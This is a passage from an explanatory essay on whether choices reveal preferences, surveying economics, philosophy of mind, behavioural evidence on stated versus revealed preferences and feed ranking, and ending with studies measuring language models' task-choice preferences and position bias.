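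An economist can reply that these men prefer loyalty to a short sentence. Sen answered in a 1977 essay, "Rational Fools", quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006). Economists use a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done, and actual choices. Sen wrote that someone who really made no distinction between these would be consistent but "must be a bit of a fool".

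Daniel Hausman sides with the economists. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), he argues that a preference, as economists use the word, is a ranking that covers everything the person finds relevant to the choice, including moral commitments. On this usage, the two friends do prefer to keep quiet. But he thinks the claim that a preference *is* a choice is completely untenable, because a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. In an example he borrows from Francesco Guala, Vincent and Tony both eat at the Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony prefers the Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed. If preferences were choices, the two men would have the same preference.

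Hausman adds that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter chooses which box to tick because of a preference about who should win, but no single voter chooses the winner. To predict how people will vote between two new candidates, an economist has to know what they liked about the old ones, and past votes help only as evidence of that.

### The case for leaving minds out

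*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Johanna Thoma, 2020) defends the behavioural reading against the argument about beliefs. Thoma accepts what she calls a limited mentalism, on which economists must describe a person's options in a way that fits what the person believes. Tony then chooses "the Bella Napoli when the Vesuvio is closed", and Vincent chooses "the Bella Napoli when the Vesuvio is open". Since these are different choices, the economist can still say that preference is choice.

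Hausman finds it awkward to say that two men who walk into the same pizzeria make different choices when nobody could see a difference in what they do. Beck adds an objection to Thoma's rule for deciding which of an option's countless features to include in its description. The rule includes a feature whenever believing that the option has it would change what the person chooses. But the obvious reason some features change people's choices is that people care about them, Beck argues, so an economist who applied the rule would in effect be gathering information about preferences.

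In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), Thoma also gives a positive argument for interpreting decision theory, the formal theory of consistent choice, without assumptions about what goes on inside the chooser. She argues that such a theory can cover choices people make after long thought, from habit or on impulse, as well as the choices of rats and pigeons, which researchers have also studied with decision theory. She adds that it can avoid ascribing some very implausible states of mind. She imagines that her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, when both were available. He easily explains the switch by saying that she likes the taste of coffee better but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second morning.

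A decision theorist, however, needs preferences that stay the same from day to day. "Coffee" and "tea" won't do as options, because the person choosing would have to prefer each to the other. The options have to be more like "coffee on a morning with no important meeting, when there is enough left for the flatmate". Thoma doubts that people usually have attitudes towards anything so detailed. She thinks such a preference is a summary of what the person chooses or would choose, and that the flatmate can use it to work out the person's simpler attitudes, such as the liking for coffee.

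This defence leaves room for facts about the actor that an observer could miss. Thoma treats the simpler attitudes as states of mind, and these are usually what an observer wants to know about. Beck, too, describes the modern doctrine as a narrow claim about a technical term, so an economist who holds it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean it in the ordinary way. Dietrich and List trace the broader doctrine, that all talk of beliefs and desires is really about what people would do, to the Vienna Circle and Gilbert Ryle. Psychologists and linguists have largely abandoned that doctrine.

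The narrow doctrine also makes it harder to explain choices. If preferring the vegetarian dish just means choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" is empty. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation need not give a cause. It can show how one choice fits into a larger pattern, as a map explains a stretch of countryside by showing where it belongs. (The comparison with a map is the economist Ian Little's, from 1949.)

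But an accurate pattern can still mislead. Beck imagines an observer who has watched Thoma only on mornings without a meeting. "She always ranks coffee above tea" perfectly summarises the choices observed, but it is false as a claim about whatever in her produces them, because a meeting would have changed her mind. A behaviourist can avoid this result by including the choices she *would* make. Hausman answers that this concedes the point, because a readiness to choose tea if she believed she had a meeting is a state of mind.

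### Preferences as real as electrons

Dietrich and List argue that economists should treat preferences as physicists treat electrons. Nobody sees an electron directly, but physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories require them. The best theories of economic decisions likewise require preferences and beliefs, so economists should accept, at least provisionally, that these are real unless they have separate reasons to doubt the theories. A state counts as a preference because of its role in motivating action, and as a belief because of its role in representing the world. Dietrich and List do not mean that economists should look for either in the brain.

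Dietrich and List use Sen's example of a polite dinner guest to show that this question matters in practice. At home the guest takes the largest apple. At a dinner party, offered a large, a medium and a small one, he takes the medium one. If the large apple has gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of apples can produce these choices, since he takes the medium apple over the small one in one case and the small one over the medium one in the other. He may be following a rule of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or acting on a complicated preference about apples in company, and his choices fit all three explanations. Dietrich and List insist that one of them can still be correct, because each implies that something different is going on in the guest. They would expect his truthful answers to questions, and perhaps his behaviour on other occasions, to differ depending on which explanation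 is correct.

Dietrich and List point out a limit to their argument. Accepting a theory commits us only to what all its acceptable versions have in common. Many utility functions fit the same choices, and one outcome may have twice the utility of another in some of them but not in others. Most economists think there is no fact about which function is right. The retired man's rewards have the same feature, as we saw. The argument gives us a reason to believe that he has preferences, but not that every number in a reward function stands for something in him.

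### Attitudes as the best interpretation

Some philosophers take a middle position between treating attitudes as mere patterns of choice and treating them as hidden inner objects. According to *interpretivism*, an actor has the attitudes that the best interpretation of it would ascribe, even if nobody has thought of that interpretation. The neighbour may therefore be wrong about the woman and the bakery, because a better-informed interpreter would disagree with him. But she could not have an attitude that no possible interpreter could discover.

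Donald Davidson arrived at this view by asking, in 1973, how anyone could understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts and when, but her acceptance depends on both what a sentence means and what she believes, just as a choice depends on both beliefs and desires. Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about her surroundings and mostly consistent, then adjusts the details. He later extended the method to preferences. Davidson thought that a creature nobody could make sense of as largely rational would have no beliefs or desires to discover, so he did not regard charity as a guess that might turn out to be false.

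David Lewis put the problem differently in 1974. He supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including everything that happens in his brain, and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes and wants. Lewis answered that the right beliefs and desires are those that best satisfy a set of principles. For example, they should make Karl's behaviour reasonable and be roughly the ones that somebody with his history ought to have. In a passage that Thoma quotes, Lewis called decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons".

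These principles resemble Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. But Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must add those assumptions to the data, so the man who seeks misery always remains a possibility. For Davidson and Lewis, the principles are part of what it *means* to want something. Somebody who goes cheerfully to a café every afternoon, and whose life is otherwise ordinary, can't secretly have the opposite of all the usual desires, because nothing would make those desires his.

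Daniel Dennett's version allows the widest range of things to have attitudes. An observer takes the *intentional stance* towards something by working out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett thinks that if this method reliably predicts a wide range of the thing's behaviour, the thing really has beliefs and desires. In his example, the designer of one chess program complains that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This is true and useful to know, although no line of the rival program contains that instruction.

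Critics complain that this makes desires a mere convenience for the observer. Dennett replies that the patterns in behaviour are real. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle in a stockbroker's office but have never thought of people as wanting things. They would predict exactly how the broker's fingers move when he places an order for shares, but would not see that he could have placed the same order with countless other movements and affected the market in the same way.

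### When two interpretations are equally good

An interpretivist has to say what is true of an actor when two different interpretations are equally good. Davidson compared this to measuring temperature on two scales. The numbers differ, but whatever matters is the same on both, and it is a mistake to ask which scale is the real one. Lewis expected no serious ties. He wrote that if all the known principles were shown to allow two perfect but very different interpretations of Karl, the actor in his example, this would only prove that we had not yet found all the principles. Dennett accepts that there could be ties and that no deeper fact would settle which interpretation was right.

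Davidson's comparison works well for some of the ambiguities in the retired man's rewards. Doubling all the rewards and the noise scale only changes the units. But whether he likes the walk is more than a choice of units, because a man who likes it and a man who puts up with it for the sake of the café would behave differently if roadworks closed the square. An interpretivist can therefore say that there is a fact about which of them he is, even if the roadworks never happen and nobody finds out.

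It is harder to accept that no fact settles whether he enjoys his afternoons at all. His choices among them would not show whether he does, but an interpreter can also use other evidence. The man may hum on his way to the square, or sigh, or tell his sister that he dreads the winter. If all this evidence fitted both interpretations equally well, Davidson and Dennett would say that neither is truer than the other. Anyone who thinks that he must still be either happy or unhappy disagrees with them about what an attitude is.

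### Attitudes as inner causes

On a rival view, an attitude is an inner state that helps to cause behaviour. One of the best arguments for this view comes from Davidson himself, who believed that attitudes both cause actions and make sense of them. In a 1963 paper he pointed out that people can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it *for* that reason. Suppose the woman dislikes the bakery and is also late for work, and either would be enough to keep her walking. If she thinks only about the time as she passes, she walks past because she is late, not because she dislikes the bakery, although both reasons fit what she does. Davidson thought that only a difference in causes could explain why she acts for one reason and not the other.

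Ned Block gave another argument in 1981, with an imaginary machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever anyone types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line, so it would answer as sensibly as a person for as long as the conversation lasts. Block concluded that it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, because it does no thinking of its own. If he is right, it can't want anything either, even if it says it does. Dennett has objected that there are too many possible conversations for anyone ever to build the machine. His objection suggests that anything that behaves sensibly for long in the real world must do more than look up its answers, but it doesn't refute Block, whose question was about what thinking is.

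People who agree that attitudes are inner causes disagree about how much inner structure an attitude requires. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that someone who wants coffee must have an inner representation, something like a sentence in the brain, that stands for having coffee. By this standard, the chess program has no view about its queen. *Functionalists* require only a state that plays the right role between perception and action, whatever it is made of. Dietrich and List's argument for preferences is functionalist, and so is Beck's. Hausman, who thinks that human preferences are mental, concedes Guala's point that committees, other animals and robots can have preferences too, though with different underlying causes.

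Whichever version is right, an observer can be wrong about what an actor wants even if no amount of behaviour would reveal the mistake, because two actors with the same policy could have different internal states. An interpretivist who counts only outward behaviour would say that these actors differ in how they work, not in what they want. Lewis, who also allowed facts about Karl's brain, might disagree.

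### Four things "her own attitude" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "the actor's own attitude", which can refer to at least four things. In the earlier example, a person smokes every day while wishing to quit, and an observer infers that he likes smoking.

The observer may be trying to say what *drives the smoker's behaviour*. In that case, the inference that he likes smoking is wrong if he smokes for another reason, such as to stop the discomfort of withdrawal. To show this, the observer would have to find that he would keep smoking if he no longer liked it, but would stop if he no longer felt the discomfort. His own explanation is only evidence, and he may be mistaken.

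An attitude can also be his own because he *sincerely reports* it. If he says "I don't even like it any more" and means it, the observer's inference is wrong in this sense, even if a liking does keep him smoking. The inference could still be right only if there was a lie, a slip of the tongue or a misunderstanding. This standard is easy to apply to adults who can be asked, but under it babies and dogs have no attitudes of their own.

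Harry Frankfurt drew attention in 1971 to what people would *endorse on reflection*. He imagined two drug addicts who have the same craving and give in to it. One hates the craving and wishes it did not move him, while the other is glad to have it. Only the contented addict is wholeheartedly behind what he does. By this standard, the observer is wrong about the smoker if the smoker would disown his desire to smoke after thinking it over. A helper usually has this standard in mind when it declines to keep supplying him with cigarettes.

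Reflection may not get closer to what a person really wants, though. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. When he thinks about it, he concludes that he ought to turn Jim in, but he can't bring himself to do it. Nomy Arpaly has argued that Huck's actions express what he cares about better than his considered judgement does. Reflection also has no natural stopping point. The people who changed their minds about the Allais paradox after hearing one argument might have changed them back after hearing another.

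Finally, the observer may mean what the actor *feels*. The inference is then wrong if the observer misjudges whether the smoker enjoys cigarettes. Galen Strawson imagined creatures called Weather Watchers, who can't act at all but hope for sunshine and are disappointed by rain. If such creatures are possible, an actor can want something without any tendency to act on it. A functionalist must either deny that they want anything or explain their wanting by its effects on their other thoughts. Dietrich and List leave feelings aside, because economists who want to explain behaviour need only the role that a preference plays.

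The same inference can be right in one of these senses and wrong in the others. Suppose the woman keeps walking past the bakery because she worries about money. She tells a colleague that she doesn't care for pastries, and believes it. If she thought it over carefully, she would decide that one a week would do her good, and every morning the smell from the door makes her long for one. The neighbour who says "she dislikes the bakery" is right about what she reports, but wrong about what moves her, what she would endorse and what she feels.

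### How much the actor knows

A woman who says she would like a coffee doesn't have to watch her own behaviour to know that she wants one, and other people presume she is right. Philosophers call this *first-person authority*. It is one of the main reasons to think that an observer who has only behaviour is missing something, because the actor seems to have another source of knowledge about what she wants.

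Ryle denied that there was any such source. He thought people learn about themselves much as they learn about others, and know themselves better mostly because they are always there to observe themselves. This fits some cases, such as when someone realizes from their own irritation that they are jealous, but it fits the coffee example badly, because she can say what she wants before she has done anything.

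Davidson explained a speaker's authority about her own wants by how language works. A listener has to work out what her words mean and may get them wrong. She can't be generally wrong about what she means by them, because their meaning depends on how she uses them. So when she sincerely says "I want coffee", the listener may be wrong about what she wants because he misunderstands her words, a mistake she can't generally make herself. This explains why we presume that she is right, but it does not make her infallible, and Davidson never said that it did.

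Richard Moran has a different explanation. When someone asks the woman what she wants, she normally thinks about the coffee and the tea rather than about herself. She makes up her mind by considering which would be better, and her answer expresses the result. Her authority is like that of a person saying what she is going to do, who knows this because it is up to her. Moran contrasts this with a patient who accepts on her analyst's word that she is angry with a dead parent. The anger is hers, and she may have excellent evidence of it, but she knows about it only as another person might.

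All these accounts leave room for mistakes, but how much depends on what "her own attitude" means. There is least room if it means what she sincerely reports, since a report can't differ from itself. People have much less authority about what drives their behaviour. The woman can say that she wants coffee without knowing whether taste, habit or an advertisement made her want it, and experiments described in the next section test how often such explanations are right. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that people are unreliable even about their current experience. Many can't say with confidence, for instance, whether they think in words or in images.

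Moran's account also creates a difficulty for an observer who checks an inference by asking the actor. If she makes up her mind while answering, he learns what she wants from then on, but he may learn nothing about what she wanted on the mornings when he was only watching.

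## Do people's choices match what they say they want?

A person's answer may not reveal what they wanted before the question came up, but an observer can still compare it with what they do. Economists and psychologists have often done this and found that people's choices regularly differ from what they say they want. Either the choice or the answer may be the better guide to the person's own attitude, depending on what caused the difference and what we mean by "own attitude".

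### What people say they would pay

Suppose the neighbour asks the woman what she would pay for a pastry, and she says 5. The next day someone offers her one, and she won't pay more than 3. Economists call this gap *hypothetical bias*. It worries them because they sometimes have to rely on answers alone, for instance when they ask households how much they value a cleaner lake. In *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, List and Gallet (2001) combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about three on average.

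Later reviews suggest that the factor is often smaller. In the studies that Kanya and colleagues (2019) reviewed, hypothetical payments were on average 3.2 times as large as actual ones, but the ratio ranged from 0.7 to 11.8. When they pooled the studies statistically, the average ratio fell to 1.79. They also found that the surveys of hypothetical and actual payments differed in method, which may explain some of the gap. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, by Schmidt and Bijmolt, puts the average overstatement at 21%, so someone who would pay 10 would say 12.10. The bias was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods, so an observer can't correct for it by dividing every answer by the same number.

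These studies compare what people say they would do with what they do when they have to pay. But what people say is a forecast of their choice, and the forecast can be wrong even when they know what they like. The woman who said 5 may like pastries as much as she thought, but have forgotten when she answered what else she needed the money for.

### When a choice reveals little

When people's choices conflict with what they say they want, economists usually trust the choices. Beshears, Choi and colleagues argue in *How are Preferences Revealed?* (2008) that this is often a mistake. They contrast revealed preferences with *normative preferences*, which represent a person's actual interests. The closest sense of preference in the previous section is what the person would endorse on reflection. They name five conditions that make revealed and normative preferences more likely to differ, and illustrate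 them mainly with Americans' retirement savings.

One condition is *passive choice*. Four companies that had required employees to sign up for their savings plans began enrolling them automatically and letting them opt out. The share of employees who were members six months after being hired rose from between 25% and 43% to between 86% and 96%. Many employees probably never got round to deciding, and people may also take the default for a recommendation. An observer who took both results at face value would instead conclude that most employees didn't want to save under the old rule and that nearly all did under the new one.

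Complexity can have a similar effect. Participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on an employer's menu. This is only a correlation, but when two firms offered non-members a single ready-made combination of savings rate and investments, while keeping all the old options, participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points.

People also need personal experience to learn what suits them. They learn to pay their credit card bills on time because they are charged late fees, but a middle-aged worker gets no similar feedback on whether she is saving enough for retirement. People seem to learn little from the misfortunes of others. When Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, employees who had put their retirement savings into company shares lost those savings, yet workers at other firms did little to reduce their holdings of their own employers' shares.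 In surveys, workers rate their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. An observer who didn't know about this false belief might conclude that they enjoy taking risks.

*Marketing* can also lead people to choose against their interests. Some funds that track the same index of American shares charge about ten times as much as others, and better customer service doesn't explain why people pay the higher fees. Beshears and colleagues are less sure that branding has this effect. Someone who prefers the taste of Pepsi in a blind test, but feels good drinking Coke from a Coke bottle, may not be making a mistake by buying Coke.

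The last condition is that the benefits and drawbacks of a choice arrive at different times. The person in section 5 who joined a gym expecting to exercise, and then went home, made two contradictory choices, so they can't both be a guide to that person's interests.

None of this evidence measures people's interests directly. The savings plans show that people's choices can change greatly when nothing that plausibly matters to them has changed. At least some of those choices must therefore be poor evidence of their interests, but the plans don't show which ones.

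### Wanting without liking

A person who smokes every day while wishing to quit may understand his choice, and he goes to some trouble to get cigarettes. An observer would naturally infer that he enjoys them. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence that people can be strongly driven towards something without getting much pleasure from it. According to the theory, which Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993, dopamine in the brain produces "wanting", a pull towards a reward that can be triggered by reminders of it, but not "liking", the pleasure of having it. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and its reminders, so the wanting grows while the liking may stay the same or fade.

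The first evidence came from rats, which, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths. An observer who saw only that they ignored their food would have inferred that they didn't like it. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly without increasing their signs of pleasure. The experimenters also inferred liking from behaviour, but they used the rats' facial expressions rather than their choices.

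In people, the dissociation can go further. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and insisted that they were trying them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a low dose of morphine that they described as a placebo, but not for an actual placebo. An observer who counted the presses would have known more than the users did about what was driving them, but would have been wrong to conclude that they were enjoying the drug.

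Robinson and Berridge disagree with researchers who think that addicts take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal or out of habit. They argue that people often relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and that finding money and a dealer every day takes more ingenuity than a habit allows. They don't claim that all drug users want drugs without liking them. Only 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many users may enjoy the drug or want to fit in. To show that someone wants a thing without liking it, researchers therefore need separate evidence of how much that person likes it.

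### What a feed learns from clicks

Social media platforms infer preferences from behaviour on a very large scale, usually without such separate evidence. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post or stay on it for at least two minutes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can go wrong even if a platform cares only about its users' happiness. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

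In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability p, a post appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post it wants more with probability q. Each post also takes up time that would be worth W to the user elsewhere.

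The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average. The impulsive self then keeps the user scrolling through another p/(1 − p) posts, which give the reflective self nothing and still cost W each. So, on average,

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self avoids the platform. The table shows four feeds for a user with v = 2 and W = 1.

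| Feed | q | p | Average session, in posts | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

A platform that looks only at session length can't distinguish the second feed from the third. If it keeps making the posts more tempting, it will see sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits. People may also scroll for longer because the posts are better, so the model doesn't imply that engagement is always misleading. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones.

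In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter with 806 American users to find out how far its feed departs from what users say they want. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

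Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the most recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Those political tweets expressed much more anger, and the algorithm's selection as a whole made users feel worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. Users' behaviour therefore conflicted with their stated preferences mainly over politics, and even there the difference was modest.

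Milli and colleagues also built a feed for each user from the ten tweets that the user said they most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan, mostly because fewer came from the other political side and fewer attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so asking people what they want does not necessarily reveal fairer or calmer preferences. However, users chose from only about twenty tweets, and might have welcomed polite ones from their opponents had there been more.

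### What happens when people choose actively

People may see posts they don't want because they give in to impulses, or because they never really chose what to see. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026) tested the second explanation in a field experiment with more than 3,000 American Facebook users. The users marked their ideal combination of political slant and reliability on a chart. On average, the news pages they followed were more partisan than this ideal, by roughly the distance between MSNBC and *The New York Times*, and 15 points less reliable on a 100-point scale. Only 28% said they typically found the pages they followed by searching for them, and 70% couldn't remember the last one they had followed.

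About a week later, the researchers showed some users a list of news pages with buttons to follow or unfollow them. They gave these users no new information and no reward for making changes, yet 71% made at least one change, and their selections moved closer to the ideals they had stated earlier. The changes were still in place four weeks later. Other users, who received information about how reliable the pages were but no buttons, added 0.09 pages on average, compared with 1.9 for those who had only the buttons.

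To check whether users had made these changes to please the researchers, Braghieri and colleagues had another group withdraw the researchers' access to their Facebook pages before choosing, and asked for access again only a month later. This group behaved much like users who received the same buttons and information but whose choices the researchers could see. Much of the original gap therefore seems to have come from passive choice, as Beshears and colleagues would have expected.

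False beliefs also contributed. Users judged the partisanship of their pages fairly well but judged their reliability poorly. An observer who saw someone follow an unreliable page might infer that the person doesn't care about accuracy, when they want accurate news and think the page provides it. Reliability rose clearly only among users who received both the buttons and the information.

For *News Customization with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) built an app that let people choose the style of their news. An AI system rewrote Associated Press articles without changing the events reported, and the researchers paid people to use the app for ten days. Readers who could choose a "facts only" style spent 46% of their time in it and 18% in the default style. Readers who had complained beforehand that the news was too opinionated or too complex tended to choose the style that addressed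 their complaint.

Readers in a control group couldn't choose a style and were each given one at random, without a label. After the payments stopped, they spent about the same amount of time on the app whichever style they had, including the negative one, which readers with a choice hardly ever used. But the control group was less satisfied with its news than readers who could choose, largely because of those given the negative or politically slanted styles. An observer who relied on reading time would have concluded that the control group didn't mind negative news. All the participants had wanted to try an app with AI-written news, so other readers may have different tastes.

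How people are asked what they want also seems to matter. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants interviewed about what they wanted preferred a feed based on their answers 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. Participants who used a structured manual method instead were almost evenly split.

### What people don't know about their own choices

People can usually also say why their behaviour differs from what they want. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 young Americans who engaged with low-quality posts despite wanting high-quality news. The interviewees blamed the platforms' algorithms, which they said put engagement before quality. They may well be right, but people make surprising mistakes about what drives their own behaviour.

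The best-known evidence comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of stockings arranged in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with general theories about why people act, which an outsider could apply just as well.

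Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) have questioned this example. If the shoppers went from left to right and kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse than the one before, they were comparing quality, as they said, and position affected only the order of the comparisons. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people know the processes that lead to a choice, but did not deny that people know what they like. So even if Nisbett and Wilson are right, the shoppers could still be trusted about which pair they preferred.

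Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. In most of the other cases, they explained a choice they had never made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none.

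His explanation can't have described why he chose as he did. Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*. In a later experiment, people who saw the same pairs again were more likely to choose the face they had wrongly been told was their choice. Asking for a reason may therefore change what someone prefers. These experiments are weaker evidence about strong preferences, since few people can have cared much which of two strangers they picked.

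Other people may sometimes know a person better than that person does. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Simine Vazire had 165 people rate their own personalities and collected ratings of them from their friends and from strangers. She compared the ratings with how the participants behaved in a series of tests. Participants were the best judges of their own anxiety and self-esteem, but their friends were better judges of traits related to intellect, such as intelligence and creativity. All three groups judged traits like talkativeness about equally well. Vazire explains that anxiety is hard to see from outside, and that people's wish to think well of themselves distorts their view of their own intelligence.

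Her study measured traits, not desires. If the same pattern holds for desires, an observer should trust what people say about desires that don't show, but be more careful when one answer is much more flattering than another. The observer could then believe the woman about whether the smell of the bakery tempts her, but perhaps not about whether she walks past out of self-control or because she can't afford to go in.

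### Which choices should count?

If neither choices nor answers are always reliable, an observer might keep the choices and discard the bad ones. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel worked out such a method in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They describe each choice by the menu X of available options and by a condition d, such as which option is the default or how long before the event the person decides. Let C(X, d) be the options that the person would choose from that menu under that condition. Then x is better for the person than y if

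y is not in C(X, d), for every X that contains both x and y and for every d.

Option x counts as better than option y if the person would never choose y when x was available. An observer can apply this test without knowing anything about hidden preferences, but it often fails to rank the options. The gym member chooses to exercise when deciding in advance and to go home when deciding on the day, so neither option counts as better.

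Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the observer to leave out choices that people make when they misunderstand their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look left when the traffic is coming from the right, so stepping out is not evidence that they want to be run over. Bernheim and Rangel hope that evidence about attention, memory and learning will show which other choices to leave out.

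Critics object that much of the result depends on the observer's own values. The method treats something as a condition only if it should make no difference to how well off the person is, which the observer has to judge. With Sen's polite dinner guest, the observer must decide whether the presence of other people is a condition or part of what the guest is choosing. Evidence about the brain can show that the gym member decides differently on the day, but not, by itself, that this decision is the mistaken one.

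Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) object that removing errors from someone's choices may not leave a consistent set of preferences. They imagine someone who reasons perfectly and knows all the relevant facts, but still feels like having cake when the cake is at the front of a cafeteria display and fruit when the fruit is in front. This person makes no mistake that an observer could correct.

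The observer will conclude that exercising is better if he leaves out the choices the gym member makes on the day, and that going home is better if he leaves out the ones made in advance. Beshears and colleagues acknowledge that such cases require additional normative assumptions. An observer who admires self-discipline will probably find it obvious that he should leave out the choices made on the day, but one who thinks people worry too much about the future may find it just as obvious that he should leave out the earlier ones.

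## Do AI models' choices match what they say they prefer?

Researchers can ask a language model what it prefers and then observe what it chooses, as they can with a person. They can also give the model the same choice thousands of times, changing a word or swapping the order of the options, without earlier attempts affecting later ones. Models' choices often differ from their stated preferences, as people's do, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how the researchers ask.

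The simplest method is to describe two outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and the gift of a kayak, and ask which one the model prefers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) used this method, and *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses that work as a baseline. *Utility Engineering* found that more capable models had stronger preferences and more coherent ones, meaning that they less often ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. These are stated preferences, because the models' answers didn't bring about either outcome.

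Other researchers describe a concrete situation, such as a driverless car about to hit five pedestrians, and ask the model what to do. They often call the answers revealed preferences. Wang and colleagues object that such a choice is still hypothetical, because the model has little reason to think it is controlling a car. In their own experiments, a model had to carry out the task it chose.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

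Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten developers. A model saw two tasks, wrote "A" or "B" on the first line of its reply, and then did the task it had picked. Some choices were between a shorter and a longer version of one task, some between two questions to answer, and some between two pieces of professional work. (The researchers cut off the professional work after 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, but the models didn't know that they would.)

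To turn the choices into a ranking, the researchers fitted a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives every option a score. They report the scores in the same units as chess ratings. If the scores of options i and j are sᵢ and sⱼ, and i comes first, then

P(i) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ + α)/400)).

This is softmax choice between two options, except that it includes a number α for the model's *position bias*, its tendency to pick whatever comes first. Without this bias, a model would pick the higher-scoring option 76% of the time when it is 200 points ahead, and 97% of the time when it is 600 points ahead.

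Position bias was large in several models. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had a position bias (α) of 483 points when it chose between questions. If it scores one question 200 points above another, it will pick that question 98% of the time when it comes first, but only 16% of the time when it comes second. An observer who always listed the higher-scoring question second would conclude that the model preferred the other one. Wang and colleagues randomised the order to estimate the bias and remove it from the scores. On the professional tasks, the same model's bias was 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first of two equally liked tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second option by 639 points. Models that reason before they answer were less affected, with an average bias of about 100 points.

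Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the computation behind a model's decisions can be inspected, so observers don't always have to count its choices. Before a model writes "A" or "B", it computes a score for each, and the gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds that it will write one instead of the other. The observer can therefore calculate the exact policy for that choice, which we could only assume for the retired man. Buchanan and Foster use these gaps to test how well models obey the axioms of utility theory. Wang and colleagues report that all the models they tested avoided risk in economic decisions, but to very different degrees.

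### What the models chose

In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues used three tedious tasks (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three creative ones (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Each task had a shorter version and a longer one with twice as many items. Most models picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when the researchers compared tasks that needed equally long replies. This difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of ability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that don't, though the second figure could be due to chance.

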